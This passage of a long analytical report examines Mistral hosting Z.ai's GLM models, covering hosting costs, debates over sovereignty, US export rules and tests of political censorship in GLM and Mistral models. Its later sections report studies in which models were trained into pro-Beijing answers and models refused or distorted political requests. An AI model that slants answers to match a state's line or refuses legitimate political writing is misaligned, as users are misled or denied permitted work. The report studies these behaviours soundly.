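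His reasons hold up fairly well. Outside tests had placed GLM-5.2 near the top, developers were using it heavily, and the licence allowed Mistral to sell it. He did not explain why customers needed it alongside Mistral's own models. TechCentral.ie's *Mistral to host external models, GLM first* (2026) gave an example of how customers might use both, with Mistral's models for general tasks and GLM-5.2 for complex coding and agents. Mistral had been selling its own Medium 3.5 for coding and agents since April.

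## What Mistral gained from hosting a rival's model

Mistral explained the GLM service by what its customers wanted. In the August announcement, Mistral AI (2026) wrote that AI systems had come to combine models suited to different work, and that customers should be able to choose among them "without fragmenting where their AI runs". The company did not discuss what it would earn from GLM or whether running such a large model would help it with one of its own.

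Le Recul called the hosting a deliberate strategy. TechCentral.ie described Mistral as expanding from only making models to also supplying infrastructure. Both explanations fit Mensch's testimony to lawmakers in May that the margin on hosting helps pay for training new models.

### What a host pays for

A company that trains a large model spends heavily before the model earns any revenue. A host of GLM-5.2 avoids that expense because Z.ai has already paid for the training and the MIT licence is free. The host still pays for chips, buildings, electricity and engineers. Most of these costs are the same whether the chips are busy or idle, so the host's profit depends mainly on how much paid work it can find for them.

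Heavy traffic also makes each token cheaper to produce. To generate a token, the chips have to read the parameters it uses from memory. GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion parameters per token, so serving a single user means reading about 40 gigabytes for each token, at one byte per parameter. But a server can generate tokens for many users at once, reading each parameter only once for all of them. If 500 users' tokens together needed all 753 billion parameters, the server would read 753 gigabytes, or about 1.5 gigabytes per user. The actual saving is smaller because the server also has to read data from each user's own conversation.

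A host does better with a popular model than an obscure one, and GLM-5.2 was already popular. Mistral also had little European competition, as AI-Radar noted in June.

Adding a model has fixed costs too. Mistral has to keep a full copy of GLM in memory in every region where it serves the model, even at night when few developers are working. It probably also needs spare capacity to meet the uptime commitment in its Priority Tier. During October it was running both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 while customers moved from one to the other.

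Hosting is also the simplest way for Mistral to make money from GLM's popularity. Mistral can charge customers for a licence to run some of its larger models in their own data centres, but they can download GLM without paying Mistral.

### A break-even calculation

Mistral has not published what GLM costs it to run, but Mensch's industry figures allow a rough illustration. He put the cost of a gigawatt of hosting capacity at $10 billion a year, which is $10,000 per kilowatt. If a server with eight AI chips draws 15 kilowatts, including cooling, and one such server can run GLM, it would cost $150,000 a year, or about $17 an hour.

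Suppose also that customers use it only for coding tasks like the example priced earlier. The table shows how many of these tasks the server would have to complete each hour to cover its cost.

| Service | Revenue per task | Tasks per hour to break even |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, standard | $0.61 | about 28 |
| GLM-5.3, European endpoint | $0.67 | about 25 |
| GLM-5.3, Priority Tier | $1.07 | about 16 |
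| GLM-5.3 Flash, standard | $0.08 | about 217 |

Mensch also said that a competent operator earns about twice what its capacity costs. To earn that much, this server would need to run about 56 standard GLM-5.3 tasks an hour. At half that load it would break even, and at a quarter it would lose more than $8 an hour. Adding a popular model makes most sense for a host that has spare capacity and too few customers for its existing models.

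At 28 tasks an hour, the server would bring in about $30 at Priority Tier rates, compared with $17 at standard rates. Some of the extra revenue would pay for the capacity Mistral has to hold in reserve. Mistral has little room to charge extra for GLM itself because other hosts can sell the same weights, but it can charge extra for location and reliability.

The Flash model shows how quickly the developer of an open model can reduce what hosts earn from it. Z.ai first released Flash anonymously as Ox Alpha. Fortune (2026) reported in late August that Z.ai had confirmed the model was its own and set a low price for it, which Mistral later matched. Mistral earns about an eighth as much from the example task with Flash as with GLM-5.3, although Flash uses nearly half as many active parameters. Flash also takes up less memory and can run on fewer chips, so the 217 tasks in the table overstate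 the difficulty, but the price still falls much more than the computation.

This doesn't count revenue that Mistral might lose on its own models. Without caching, the example task brings in $1.62 with GLM and about $1.88 with Mistral Medium 3.5. A customer who switches from Medium 3.5 to GLM therefore brings in slightly less revenue, but one who would otherwise have gone to Scaleway or an American host adds revenue. Mistral released no new general-purpose model of its own between April and October, so it had good reason to worry about customers leaving.

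### Practice for serving Mistral Large 4

Hosting GLM might also have helped Mistral prepare to serve Large 4, which is a similar mixture-of-experts model. Le Fil IA gives Large 4's size as 1,050 billion parameters with 49 billion active, while Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives 1,000 billion with 52 billion active. By either count, Large 4 is larger than GLM-5.2 but has a comparable number of active parameters.

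Hosting GLM and hosting Large 4 involve some of the same work. Models of this size don't fit on one chip, so the host has to divide each one among several and pass each token to the chips that hold the right parameters. It also has to schedule requests of very different lengths and keep cached text ready for reuse. Engineers who had solved these problems for GLM would probably reuse some of their software for Large 4.

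But Mistral already had a very large model of its own to learn from. Large 3, which it released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, according to heise online's *Mistral 3*. The table compares the memory each model needs, assuming one byte per parameter, with the 1,128 gigabytes on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips.

| Model | Active parameters | Memory for weights | Memory left on the server |
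|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 41 billion | 675 GB | 453 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 40 billion | 753 GB | 375 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 49 billion | 1,050 GB | 78 GB |

The memory left over has to hold the conversations of everyone using the server. Large 3 and GLM-5.2 both leave plenty of room. Large 4 leaves so little that a host would want newer chips with more memory, a larger group of chips, or a more compressed version of the model. Large 4 is about 39% larger than GLM-5.2, which is only about 12% larger than Large 3, so running GLM would have taught Mistral little about serving larger models that it hadn't already learned from Large 3.

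Compression greatly affects this comparison. The full download of GLM-5.2 is 1.51 terabytes, as Willison noted, because Z.ai stores each parameter in that version in two bytes. It would not fit on the H200 server. Mistral has not disclosed which version it runs or on which chips.

Hosting GLM may have been more useful as practice in serving very long requests. GLM-5.2 and Large 4 both have a context window of one million tokens, while Large 3's is 256,000. A single conversation near the million-token limit can take up a large share of a server's spare memory, and a coding agent may return to the same conversation dozens of times. Mistral already sold Medium 3.5 for coding agents, but GLM gave it paying customers with much longer inputs before Large 4 was ready.

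Some of that experience would not carry over. GLM-5.2 has its own method of choosing which earlier tokens to compare with a new one, and its own format for calling functions, so Mistral would have to redo at least part of this work for Large 4.

Mistral also had little time to practise. Its documentation dates GLM-5.2's arrival on the platform to 6 August, exactly two months before the Large 4 preview. LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026) called the cost of inference Large 4's biggest weakness. Mistral may still have learned something from hosting GLM, since a model can be expensive because of its size or the length of its answers. Le Fil IA reported that Artificial Analysis found Large 4 very verbose.

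Mistral's later additions to the service are better evidence. It added GLM-5.3 Flash two weeks after the preview of Large 4, and GLM-5.4 in December. If Mistral had hosted GLM mainly as practice for Large 4, it would have had little reason to keep adding models once Large 4 was running. Mistral probably wanted the service for commercial reasons, with practice as a useful side effect.

### How much GLM could add to Mistral's revenue

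Mistral was growing quickly before it added any outside model. Asplund, in *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*, estimated its annualised revenue at $400 million in January 2026, about twenty times as much as a year earlier. Annualised revenue projects a company's current recurring sales over a full year, so it exceeds actual sales when the company is growing.

daily.dev's *How France's Mistral Built A $14 Billion AI Empire* gives revenue of $200 million for 2025. That is consistent with annualised revenue rising steadily from $20 million to $400 million during the year, which would produce about $210 million in sales. To reach Mensch's target of €1 billion by the end of 2026, Mistral would have to nearly triple its annualised revenue from the January level.

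GLM could have supplied only a modest part of that increase. Developers ran 3.14 trillion tokens through GLM-5.2 on OpenRouter in the July week for which Lingua Sinica published the platform's ranking, equivalent to about three million of the example coding tasks. If Mistral had served all of that usage at its standard price, it would have earned about $1.8 million that week, or $95 million over a year. The yearly total would be about $250 million if no tokens were cached, but coding agents usually reuse a lot of text, which can be cached.

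Mistral could not have won all of that traffic, because it was competing with at least sixteen other hosts. It could also sell GLM to companies that don't use OpenRouter, so $95 million is not a strict upper limit. But at a gross margin of 50%, $95 million in revenue would cover less than 5% of the €1 billion that Mistral was spending on research and development in 2026. Revenue from GLM could help pay for chips that would otherwise sit idle, but it could not finance Mistral's next generation of models.

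Demand was growing from a low level. Fortune reported that 6.1% of businesses with AI spending used platforms offering open-source and Chinese models in July, up from 4.5% in January. The figure comes from an article on American businesses, while Mistral makes about three-quarters of its sales in Europe. It also counts a company that spends a few dollars as much as one that spends millions, which helps explain why it is so much lower than Chinese models' share of tokens on OpenRouter.

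Having the best model matters less to much of Mistral's business than these token calculations suggest. According to daily.dev, the company sends engineers to work closely with customers, who include HSBC, Tesco and several European governments. Szczepanski argued in *Mistral AI: Sovereignty as a Business Model* (May 2026) that Mistral had turned its relative weakness against larger rivals into a selling point by concentrating on integration, local deployment and control of data. Mistral can sell all three with another developer's model. A bank that wants an agent connected to its internal systems may care more about who installs and runs the agent than about who trained the model.

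### Selling computing capacity in advance

GLM matters more to Mistral as a way to fill data centres than as a product. The Swedish and French sites that Mensch listed in May total 105 megawatts. By his industry figures, that much capacity would cost about $1 billion a year and could earn about $2 billion, five times Mistral's annualised revenue in January. Mistral would use some of the capacity to train models but would need many more customers to fill the rest.

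The plan for up to one gigawatt by 2030 is even larger, and would cost $10 billion a year, 25 times Mistral's annualized revenue in January. A company of that size can't safely build so much capacity before it has customers. Lenders and investors would also want evidence that someone will pay for it.

Mistral asks large organisations to commit together for several years. It turns their commitments into European Compute Units, which give them access to infrastructure that Mistral builds. Mistral therefore knows, before it builds, how much capacity it can sell. It wrote that the combined demand would help determine where the capacity goes and whom it serves, and argued that no participant could secure infrastructure on this scale alone.

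Outside models make such a commitment less risky for the customer, because nobody knows in 2026 which company will have the best open model in 2029. A customer that could use its units only for Mistral's models would lose out if Mistral fell behind, as it had during the summer. Mistral lets participants use their capacity for any product on Mistral Compute, its infrastructure service, "as their needs evolve". The announcement does not specify whether this includes every outside model on the platform. If it does, a customer can commit to Mistral's data centres without depending on Mistral's own models to stay competitive.

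This is an inference from how the offer works. Mistral has not given it as a reason for adding GLM, and the customer quotes in the announcement support it only to a limited extent. Matan Grinberg, chief executive of the coding-agent company Factory, welcomed the chance to run open models under strict regional controls. His company needs good coding models and has little reason to care which developer supplies them.

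The executives who endorsed the computing plan came from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines; CMA CGM, a French shipping group; Amadeus, which runs travel booking systems; and Caisse des Dépôts, a French public financial institution. They praised the idea of long-term European capacity but did not mention outside models. Mistral did not disclose how much capacity any of these companies had committed to buy.

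Several of them also had existing ties to Mistral. ASML led the $2 billion funding round that valued the company at $13.8 billion, according to Asplund. Caisse des Dépôts had announced a partnership with Mistral in May. CMA CGM said it was already deploying Mistral's technology among thousands of employees. Their support shows that Mistral could get existing partners to back the plan, which is easier than finding new customers for a gigawatt of capacity.

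The strategy also brings Mistral into competition with companies that help it sell. In the same announcement, Mistral told customers that its own models would remain available through partners. Cloud companies that sell Mistral's models often sell many others too, which gives a customer who wants both Mistral's models and GLM a reason to buy from a cloud company. Adding GLM gives that customer a reason to buy from Mistral directly, and Mistral then keeps the revenue from the computing as well as the model.

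Customers on the platform can easily try Large 4, but they can also leave almost as easily because other hosts offer GLM through similar interfaces. Multi-year commitments would be more likely to keep them than the GLM service is.

Olivier Sichel, the head of Caisse des Dépôts, called Mistral Compute a "European neocloud", a term for companies that rent out AI chips. He also said that Europe must innovate "without relying on foreign actors". His comment appeared in the announcement where Mistral introduced a Chinese company's model as the first outside addition to its platform.

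## The dispute over sovereignty

Sovereign AI means that a country or company controls the models, data and computing behind its AI, though people who use the term disagree about how much control it requires. Mistral presented its August announcement as a step towards sovereignty for its customers, and in it introduced a model made in Beijing. Most of the objections that followed concern how broadly the term should apply.

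### The size of the controversy

Few people objected in public. Techzine covered the announcement as ordinary business news. The most direct criticism came two weeks later from Le Recul, a French site that checks claims about AI. Le Recul wrote that the hosting was "not a scandal" and was probably the right commercial decision, but objected that Mistral was changing what "sovereign" covers in the contracts that European companies were about to sign.

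A sharper attack came in November, when Mendès France (2026) argued in *Europe, we have a problem* that running a model in Paris changes little if it absorbed the Chinese Communist Party's line in training. He asked Mistral for comment and got no reply. He also complained that Europe seemed "apathetic" about a subject Americans were discussing. The politicians he cited were members of the US House of Representatives, whose committees had questioned Airbnb and the maker of the coding tool Cursor in April, and DoorDash in July, about their use of Chinese models. He wanted European politicians to take up the issue, but named none who had done so in the three months since Mistral's announcement.

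Mistral's competitors had little reason to complain, since many of them also offered Chinese models. Mendès France listed OVHcloud, Scaleway, IONOS and Deutsche Telekom among the European companies that do. The French state does too, through Albert API, its AI platform for public bodies, which more than 70 public projects use. Mendès France (2026), in *Le « prompt power » chinois, épisode 2*, reported that the platform offered one model from Alibaba and one from DeepSeek. The DeepSeek trial began on 26 July, two weeks before Mistral's announcement.

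Le Recul called Mistral the first leading European company to draw the logical conclusion from China's free models. That is true, at most, of European companies that also train their own large models. The University of Potsdam had already connected its AI service to DeepSeek in February 2025. The decision to host Chinese models looked stranger coming from Mistral than from a cloud company because Mistral had presented itself as the European alternative.

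### A concession about Mistral's own models

Le Recul wrote that Europe's AI champion was running a model it had not designed, from China, the country against which Europe was supposed to be building its sovereignty. Observers could easily conclude that Mistral needed GLM because its own models were not good enough.

Mistral replied that customers need different models for different work. In the announcement, it listed extended reasoning, high-volume production and work shaped around a company's own data, and wrote that it builds models for each. This would be more convincing if GLM-5.2 did a job that Mistral's own models didn't. In its documentation, Mistral recommends GLM-5.2 for coding and agents that need a long context window, but it was already selling Medium 3.5 for coding and agents. Lacroix's explanation, that everyone loved GLM and there was no good reason to do without it, comes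 closer to accepting the criticism than answering it.

Mensch had already conceded in June that Mistral did not yet own the best language models. Outside observers were also taking GLM seriously before Mistral hosted it. Barczentewicz wrote in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* that he could probably do most of his usual work with it, given "a bit more hand-holding and manual review" than the American models needed. He guessed that it was four or five months behind Claude Opus 4.8. Mistral would have struggled to persuade programmers to ignore a free model that close to the leaders.

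The concession hurts Mistral more than it would hurt an ordinary cloud company, because Mistral asks customers to choose it for being European and is now adding a Chinese model. According to *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?*, on the French developer site Developpez.com, Mistral had gone from competing directly with OpenAI to specialising in European digital sovereignty. The article said Mistral had lost ground to American and Chinese companies because it was short of computing power and money.

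The objection, then, was largely right about coding in August. Mistral was still building large models, however, and opened the preview of Large 4 eight weeks later.

### Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3

Le Recul also argued that Mistral's reliance on Chinese work had begun eight months before the GLM announcement. Mistral released Large 3, then its flagship, in December 2025. Researchers compared Large 3's configuration file, which lists a model's dimensions, with that of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model released a year earlier, and found that the two designs were nearly the same.

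| | DeepSeek V3 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 675 billion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 41 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Hidden dimension | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Attention | latent | latent |
| Experts | 256 per layer | half as many, each twice as large |

The hidden dimension is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token as it passes through the layers. Latent attention stores a compressed record of earlier tokens, so that long conversations take up less memory. A mixture-of-experts model divides its work among blocks of parameters called experts. Halving the number of experts and doubling their size leaves their total parameter count unchanged, which helps explain why the two models are almost the same size.

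Mistral almost certainly started from DeepSeek's published architecture, because independently developed designs are very unlikely to share 61 layers, a dimension of 7,168 and the same unusual form of attention.

Sharing an architecture is different from copying weights. The architecture determines how many parameters a model has and how they connect. Training sets the values of those parameters, called weights, which determine what the model knows and how it answers. Two companies that started with the same architecture and random weights, then trained on different text, would end up with different models.

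Large 3 uses Mistral's own tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, and Le Recul concluded from this that Mistral had trained the model from scratch. A model learns a separate set of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, so DeepSeek's weights would not work properly with Mistral's vocabulary. This is good evidence, though a developer can fit a new tokeniser to existing weights and then retrain them. Le Recul stressed that nobody had accused Mistral of anything illegitimate, and that researchers publish architectures so that others can use them.

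The resemblance suggests that Chinese developers were ahead in designing large open models by late 2025. It is weaker evidence that Mistral depended on them. DeepSeek can't withdraw a design it has already published, and Mistral can alter it and train new versions without DeepSeek's help. With GLM, by contrast, Mistral takes the finished weights and waits for Z.ai to improve them.

### What a GLM customer controls

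Mistral AI wrote that control over where AI runs is "only one part of AI sovereignty", and that every company and country should also control the models it uses and the computing capacity it needs. This definition is broader than "located in Europe", which is all that critics of the word "sovereign" often suspect it means.

Later in the same announcement, however, it said sovereignty rests on operational control, assured access to computing and "choice of intelligence". Choosing a model from a list gives a customer less power than controlling the model. A bank that can pick between GLM and Medium 3.5 has more options than before, but no say in how Z.ai trains the next GLM.

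The table separates four things that a customer might want to control and compares them with what Mistral's GLM service provides.

| Object of control | What the service provides | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Inference in a chosen region, with limited transfers elsewhere | Mistral |
| Computing | Access to Mistral's servers, with an uptime commitment at extra cost | Mistral and its suppliers |
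| Weights already published | Use of Mistral's copy; the licence lets customers download their own | Nobody, once the customer has a copy |
| Future versions | Access if Z.ai publishes them and Mistral adds them | Z.ai, the Chinese government and Mistral |

Mistral's case for sovereignty is strongest on data. A European company that uses GLM through the European endpoint deals with a French supplier under a European contract and doesn't need to send its prompts to China. Mendès France, who is otherwise critical, credits European hosts with keeping the data in Europe.

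Mistral's computing services give customers partial sovereignty. Customers rent capacity from a European supplier but don't control the servers, which Mistral runs. The multi-year commitments Mistral is offering large organisations would give them a firmer claim on capacity. Mistral itself depends on outside suppliers for its equipment, as Mensch acknowledged in May.

Customers who want full control of the published weights have to hold their own copy. Revolut, the London-based online bank, runs GLM on its own servers to write code for its engineers, according to Mendès France. Nobody can take that model away from Revolut, but customers of Mistral's hosted service depend on Mistral to keep a model available, and it scheduled GLM-5.2 for retirement within three months of adding it. Z.ai's licence gives customers the right to keep a copy whether or not Mistral hosts the model.

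In *Chinese AI models* (2026), the consultancy Wavestone similarly advises business leaders that open-weight models offer more flexibility in deployment but "do not guarantee digital sovereignty". It says leaders still need to consider hosting and their other technological dependencies.

Other hosts use the word "sovereign" more loosely than Mistral does. Regolo, an Italian company, sells what it calls a "DeepSeek European sovereign API". Cloud Temple offers Chinese models and holds SecNumCloud, the trust label that France's cybersecurity agency awards to cloud services. Customers can learn something useful about the cloud service from such a label, but not who trained the model.

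Mendès France's main objection is that none of these controls covers what the model learned in training, including how it answers questions on subjects sensitive to Beijing. The MIT licence would allow Mistral to retrain GLM, but Mistral serves it unmodified, so its customers get the results of Z.ai's training decisions wherever the servers are.

### Future versions and the delay of GLM-5.5

Mistral's case is weakest on future versions of the models. An analyst warned Fortune (2026) in August that companies building on Chinese models might expect them to keep improving and then "wake up one day" to find that China had stopped foreign access to updates. He saw early signs that Chinese officials were debating such a restriction, as Reuters had reported in July.

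A company cut off in this way would keep its existing model, but the model would soon fall behind newer versions. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only two months after GLM-5.2.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a larger model, in November 2026 but reportedly delayed it until early 2027. Mistral could not speed up the release, so a customer who had planned a project around GLM-5.5 would have had to wait or change models, even with a European endpoint.

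The GLM-5.5 delay did little damage, though, because customers still got a new model when Mistral added GLM-5.4 in early December. European developers can also be late, as Mistral was with the model Mensch had promised for the summer. The delay is evidence that Mistral's customers depend on Z.ai's plans, but not that the Chinese government has begun to restrict exports of models.

The nine days in which only Z.ai offered GLM-5.4 are more revealing, because Z.ai or the Chinese government could lengthen such a gap to months without announcing a ban. European customers would then have to choose between Z.ai's own service and an older model.

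Mistral's best reply is that its platform makes it easier to leave GLM. If Z.ai stopped publishing weights, a customer could switch to one of Mistral's own models, or to another outside model if Mistral had added one, without moving to a new host. The customer would still have to test the replacement and adjust its software. The licence also allows Mistral to continue training the last published GLM itself, but that would be expensive and take computing power away from its own models. Either option would limit the damage from losing future versions of GLM without giving Mistral any control over them.

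### What American and European law require of a host

The US Commerce Department added Z.ai, then called Zhipu, to its Entity List on 16 January 2025. The rule, published in the US government's Federal Register (2025), covers ten Zhipu entries, including the main company in Beijing. The department said it listed these entities because they "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" through advanced AI research.

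Anyone who wants to send these companies an item covered by US export rules needs a licence, which officials presume they will refuse. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the list, explains in its *Entity List FAQs* (2025) that the restriction applies to exports from the United States, re-exports from other countries and transfers within a country. A European company could therefore break the rules by passing American chips on to Z.ai, even if the chips were already in Europe.

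In a statement published by Geopolitechs, Z.ai said that the listing had no factual basis and would not materially affect its business, because it had its own core technology. That prediction now looks too confident, given Z.ai's shortage of computing power in 2026. However, some US export controls apply to all of China, so Z.ai might have had trouble getting chips even if it had never been listed.

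Hosting GLM involves a transfer in the other direction, since Mistral takes weights that Z.ai has published and does not need to send Z.ai anything. BIS writes in its guidance that a listing "does not create a prohibition on purchases" from the company concerned. It also warns buyers of goods that are American or otherwise covered by US rules to check that the listed company obtained them with permission. That warning is easier to apply to something like a resold American chip than to weights that a Chinese company produced and gave away.

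BIS wrote this guidance about purchases in general, so applying it to a European host of free weights is an inference. The actions of American companies support that inference. Cloudflare, Together and Fireworks were all serving GLM-5.2 in June 2026, 17 months after the listing, and NVIDIA included the model in its catalogue. These companies are far more exposed to US law than Mistral is, and would have had good reason to avoid the model if their lawyers had thought hosting it was illegal.

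The listing would matter more if Mistral and Z.ai became closer partners. Mistral would need legal advice before sending Z.ai American hardware or software, or controlled technical information. The listing may also matter to customers such as defence suppliers, which might avoid a model from a company that the US government associates with the Chinese military, even if using it is legal.

The EU's AI Act places few duties on a company that only hosts another company's model. Most duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Mistral serves GLM-5.2 "without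 Mistral modifications", so it is far below that threshold. Duties such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data therefore most likely remain with Z.ai. Mistral would have separate duties for any AI system it built on GLM, such as a chatbot or an agent, depending on what the system did.

### American pressure on partners

Martina (2026), in *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, reported for Reuters on 14 August, three days after Mistral's announcement, that the State Department had drafted a letter. The draft was undated, Reuters could not find out when officials meant to send it, and the department refused to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". Le Recul overstated this when it wrote that Washington had announced, four days after Mistral's news, that it would ask its partners to choose sides.

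Washington launched Pax Silica in 2025 to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals, and about two dozen countries had joined. In July 2026 Xi Jinping launched a rival, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The State Department addressed its draft letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June. Under the draft, countries that also joined the Chinese organisation would lose their place in Pax Silica. Only Kazakhstan was known to have joined both.

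Nothing in the reported text would stop a French company from hosting Chinese weights. Pax Silica's goals are more relevant to Mistral than the letter is, because they include reducing members' reliance on adversaries for AI models. A government that took that goal seriously might eventually discourage companies from using GLM, but the draft contains no such policy.

The Next Web's *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* described Europe as "caught in the middle" and compared the letter to Washington's campaign to get its allies to remove 5G equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their networks. The diplomatic pressure is similar, but the technologies are less alike than the comparison suggests, because a phone network needs spare parts and software updates from its supplier for years, while a host can keep running GLM-5.2 indefinitely without further support from Z.ai.

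American officials also object to digital sovereignty itself. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported in June that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, had called it "backward and counterproductive". The US government wants other countries to buy American AI. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) describes a programme to export every layer of it, from infrastructure to applications, partly to keep countries from turning to China. Mistral would be an obstacle to that programme even if it sold only its own models.

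Pressure for AI sovereignty may be pushing customers towards models like GLM. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, told Axios that growing calls for sovereignty would probably lead much of the world, "at least on the margin", to prefer Chinese open-weight models to the best American ones. His prediction is consistent with the interest in GLM-5.2 that followed the June order against Anthropic. A European company that worries mainly about losing access will find a downloaded Chinese model safer than a rented American one, although hosting the model in Europe does not help if the company worries more about who shaped its answers.

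## Political censorship in GLM's answers

Chinese law requires AI services to enforce the state's limits on political speech. A developer can do this by blocking certain prompts or answers with a filter on its own servers, or by training the model to avoid or distort certain subjects. Mistral runs GLM unmodified on its own servers, so its customers avoid any filter at Z.ai but still get the results of Z.ai's training, which are part of the model's weights.

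### Filters on Z.ai's servers

Chinese companies use filters partly because training alone can't guarantee that a model will never produce forbidden text. The *Errors* page in Z.ai's developer documentation describes one such filter. If Z.ai's system detects "potentially unsafe or sensitive content" in a prompt or an answer, the customer gets error 1301 and a request to avoid such prompts. The page doesn't define "sensitive", so the filter may cover much more than politics. If the server is already streaming an answer, it omits the error code and gives the reason for stopping in a separate field. A program that ignores this field might show its user a blank or unfinished answer.

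The company TrustedRouter ran FreedomBench, a 60-question test, on GLM-4.7, an older Z.ai model, through two hosts and published the results on its blog. The model answered all 60 questions on the servers of Cerebras, an American chip company, but 27 answers came back blank on one of Z.ai's endpoints. The weights were the same both times, so the blanks most likely came from a filter at Z.ai.

This is good evidence that changing hosts can remove a layer of censorship. It is weaker evidence about what the answers say, because a model can respond to every question and still sometimes repeat the government's position.

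### Restrictions in the weights

Censorship trained into a model is harder to spot than a filter because it often appears as fluent text. *Le « prompt power » chinois, épisode 1* (Mendès France, 2026) quotes an answer in Chinese in which GLM said the government acted in June 1989 to preserve stability and social order.

A developer can deliberately train a model to give such answers, or the model can pick them up from its training text. In a Nature study, which Osmonbekov (2026) covered in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen almost no Chinese state media, on only 6,400 news examples scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model's answers were friendlier to Beijing than the original's nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic, whereas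 the original had called the country an autocracy.

There is also evidence that Z.ai's weights contain restrictions. Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) announced a version of GLM-5.1 that would fully answer questions on censored topics. The company said it had found and removed the weights responsible. It was advertising its own product, but removing weights could not have worked if the restrictions had existed only on Z.ai's servers.

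The restrictions in GLM-5.3 Flash seem to have been narrow. The research firm CTGT tested the model in August, when it was still available anonymously as Ox Alpha, by comparing its answers to sensitive prompts with its answers to closely matched neutral ones. According to The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*, the model discussed Xinjiang and Taiwan much as an American model would. But its answers about Xi Jinping and the Chinese government's legitimacy were as restricted as those of DeepSeek V4 Flash, the most censored model CTGT had tested. Seven topics accounted for almost all of the difference between the two sets of answers.

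CTGT ran this test before Z.ai released the weights, so the result may reflect both a filter and trained behaviour. It still shows why a quick trial can mislead a buyer. Someone who asked only about Taiwan would have found nothing wrong. The model also refused one prompt about the dissident Liu Xiaobo, then answered it in full when asked again with the same settings.

### Mendès France's test of European services

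The most direct evidence about GLM on Mistral's platform comes from the article Mendès France published on 7 November. Between 23 and 31 October he collected 4,409 answers from models offered by European companies and institutions. He used the APIs of Mistral and OVHcloud, and tested the Portuguese state's model Amália and EuroLLM, the European model on which Amália is based.

He asked about subjects sensitive to Beijing, including Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Tibet and Taiwan, mainly in French, English and Chinese. He asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether there are internment camps in Xinjiang, and requested pieces of writing, such as a tribute to the victims of 4 June 1989. For GLM and for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, he reported the combined share of answers that repeated Beijing's line or were refusals.

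| Model | What he counted | Chinese | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, hosted by Mistral | Propaganda or refusal | 64% | 47% in English |
| Qwen 3.5, hosted by OVHcloud | Propaganda or refusal | – | 77% in English, 44% in French |
| Mistral Medium | Denial of the Xinjiang camps | 69 of 70 | 0 of 10 in French and English |
| Amália | "No" on the camps, the Uyghurs, Mao and 1989 | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 in Portuguese, 6 of 12 in English |

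Sorting GLM's longer answers into propaganda and acceptable replies takes judgement, and the main text of the article doesn't identify who or what did the sorting. The result for Medium is easier to trust than the percentages for GLM because a flat "no" to a question about the camps needs little interpretation. The main text also gives no French figure for GLM, which many of Mistral's customers would want, and doesn't break down the 4,409 answers by model. It refers to the model only as GLM, although Mistral was serving GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash that week.

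The version could matter a lot, because Mendès France's earlier results were far better for GLM. On 24 October he reported on about 7,900 answers from four Chinese models in ten languages, including some to harmless-looking tasks such as correcting spelling. GLM repeated Beijing's line or refused in 9% of them, the lowest rate of the four. On the twenty most sensitive questions its rate was 14%, against 32% for Kimi, 43% for Qwen and 67% for DeepSeek.

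The wider range of tasks and languages helps explain the 9%, but 14% on the most sensitive questions is still far below 47%. A filter at Z.ai can't explain the increase, since the later test ran on Mistral's servers. The later tester may have used a different version of GLM, asked about more of its restricted topics, or scored the answers more strictly. The tests support the view that GLM censors some answers about Chinese politics even when Mistral hosts it, but they don't establish a single rate that a customer could rely on.

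### Mistral's own models in Chinese

The result for Mistral Medium was more surprising because the model is French. Mendès France found that 69 of its 70 answers in Chinese denied the existence of the Xinjiang camps, sometimes with the single character for "no". None of its answers in French or English did.

Ten answers are too few to rule out occasional denials in the European languages. If Medium denied the camps in a quarter of its answers, a run of ten would still contain no denials about 6% of the time. The gap between the languages is still much too large to be chance. The 70 Chinese answers show that Medium was consistent about the camps, but they all concern that one subject, so they can't be used to estimate how it handles Chinese politics in general.

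Mistral Large 4 also refused in Chinese to write a tweet, a poster or a tribute for the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre, sometimes citing Chinese law. The article's main text doesn't give the number of refusals. Mistral did not answer his request for comment, so it has offered no explanation for either model.

Training is the most likely cause, since Mistral makes and serves both models itself. Chinese text on the internet reflects decades of state control over the media, and American models trained on it show a similar slant. The Nature researchers asked several models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Osmonbekov reported that the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88.2% of the time for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o.

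American models have also applied foreign speech laws to users outside those countries. Meta's Oversight Board, which independently reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten commercial models from Australia. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for freer countries. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping, and one refusal included a note that such criticism could be illegal in China. Large 4's refusals follow the same pattern.

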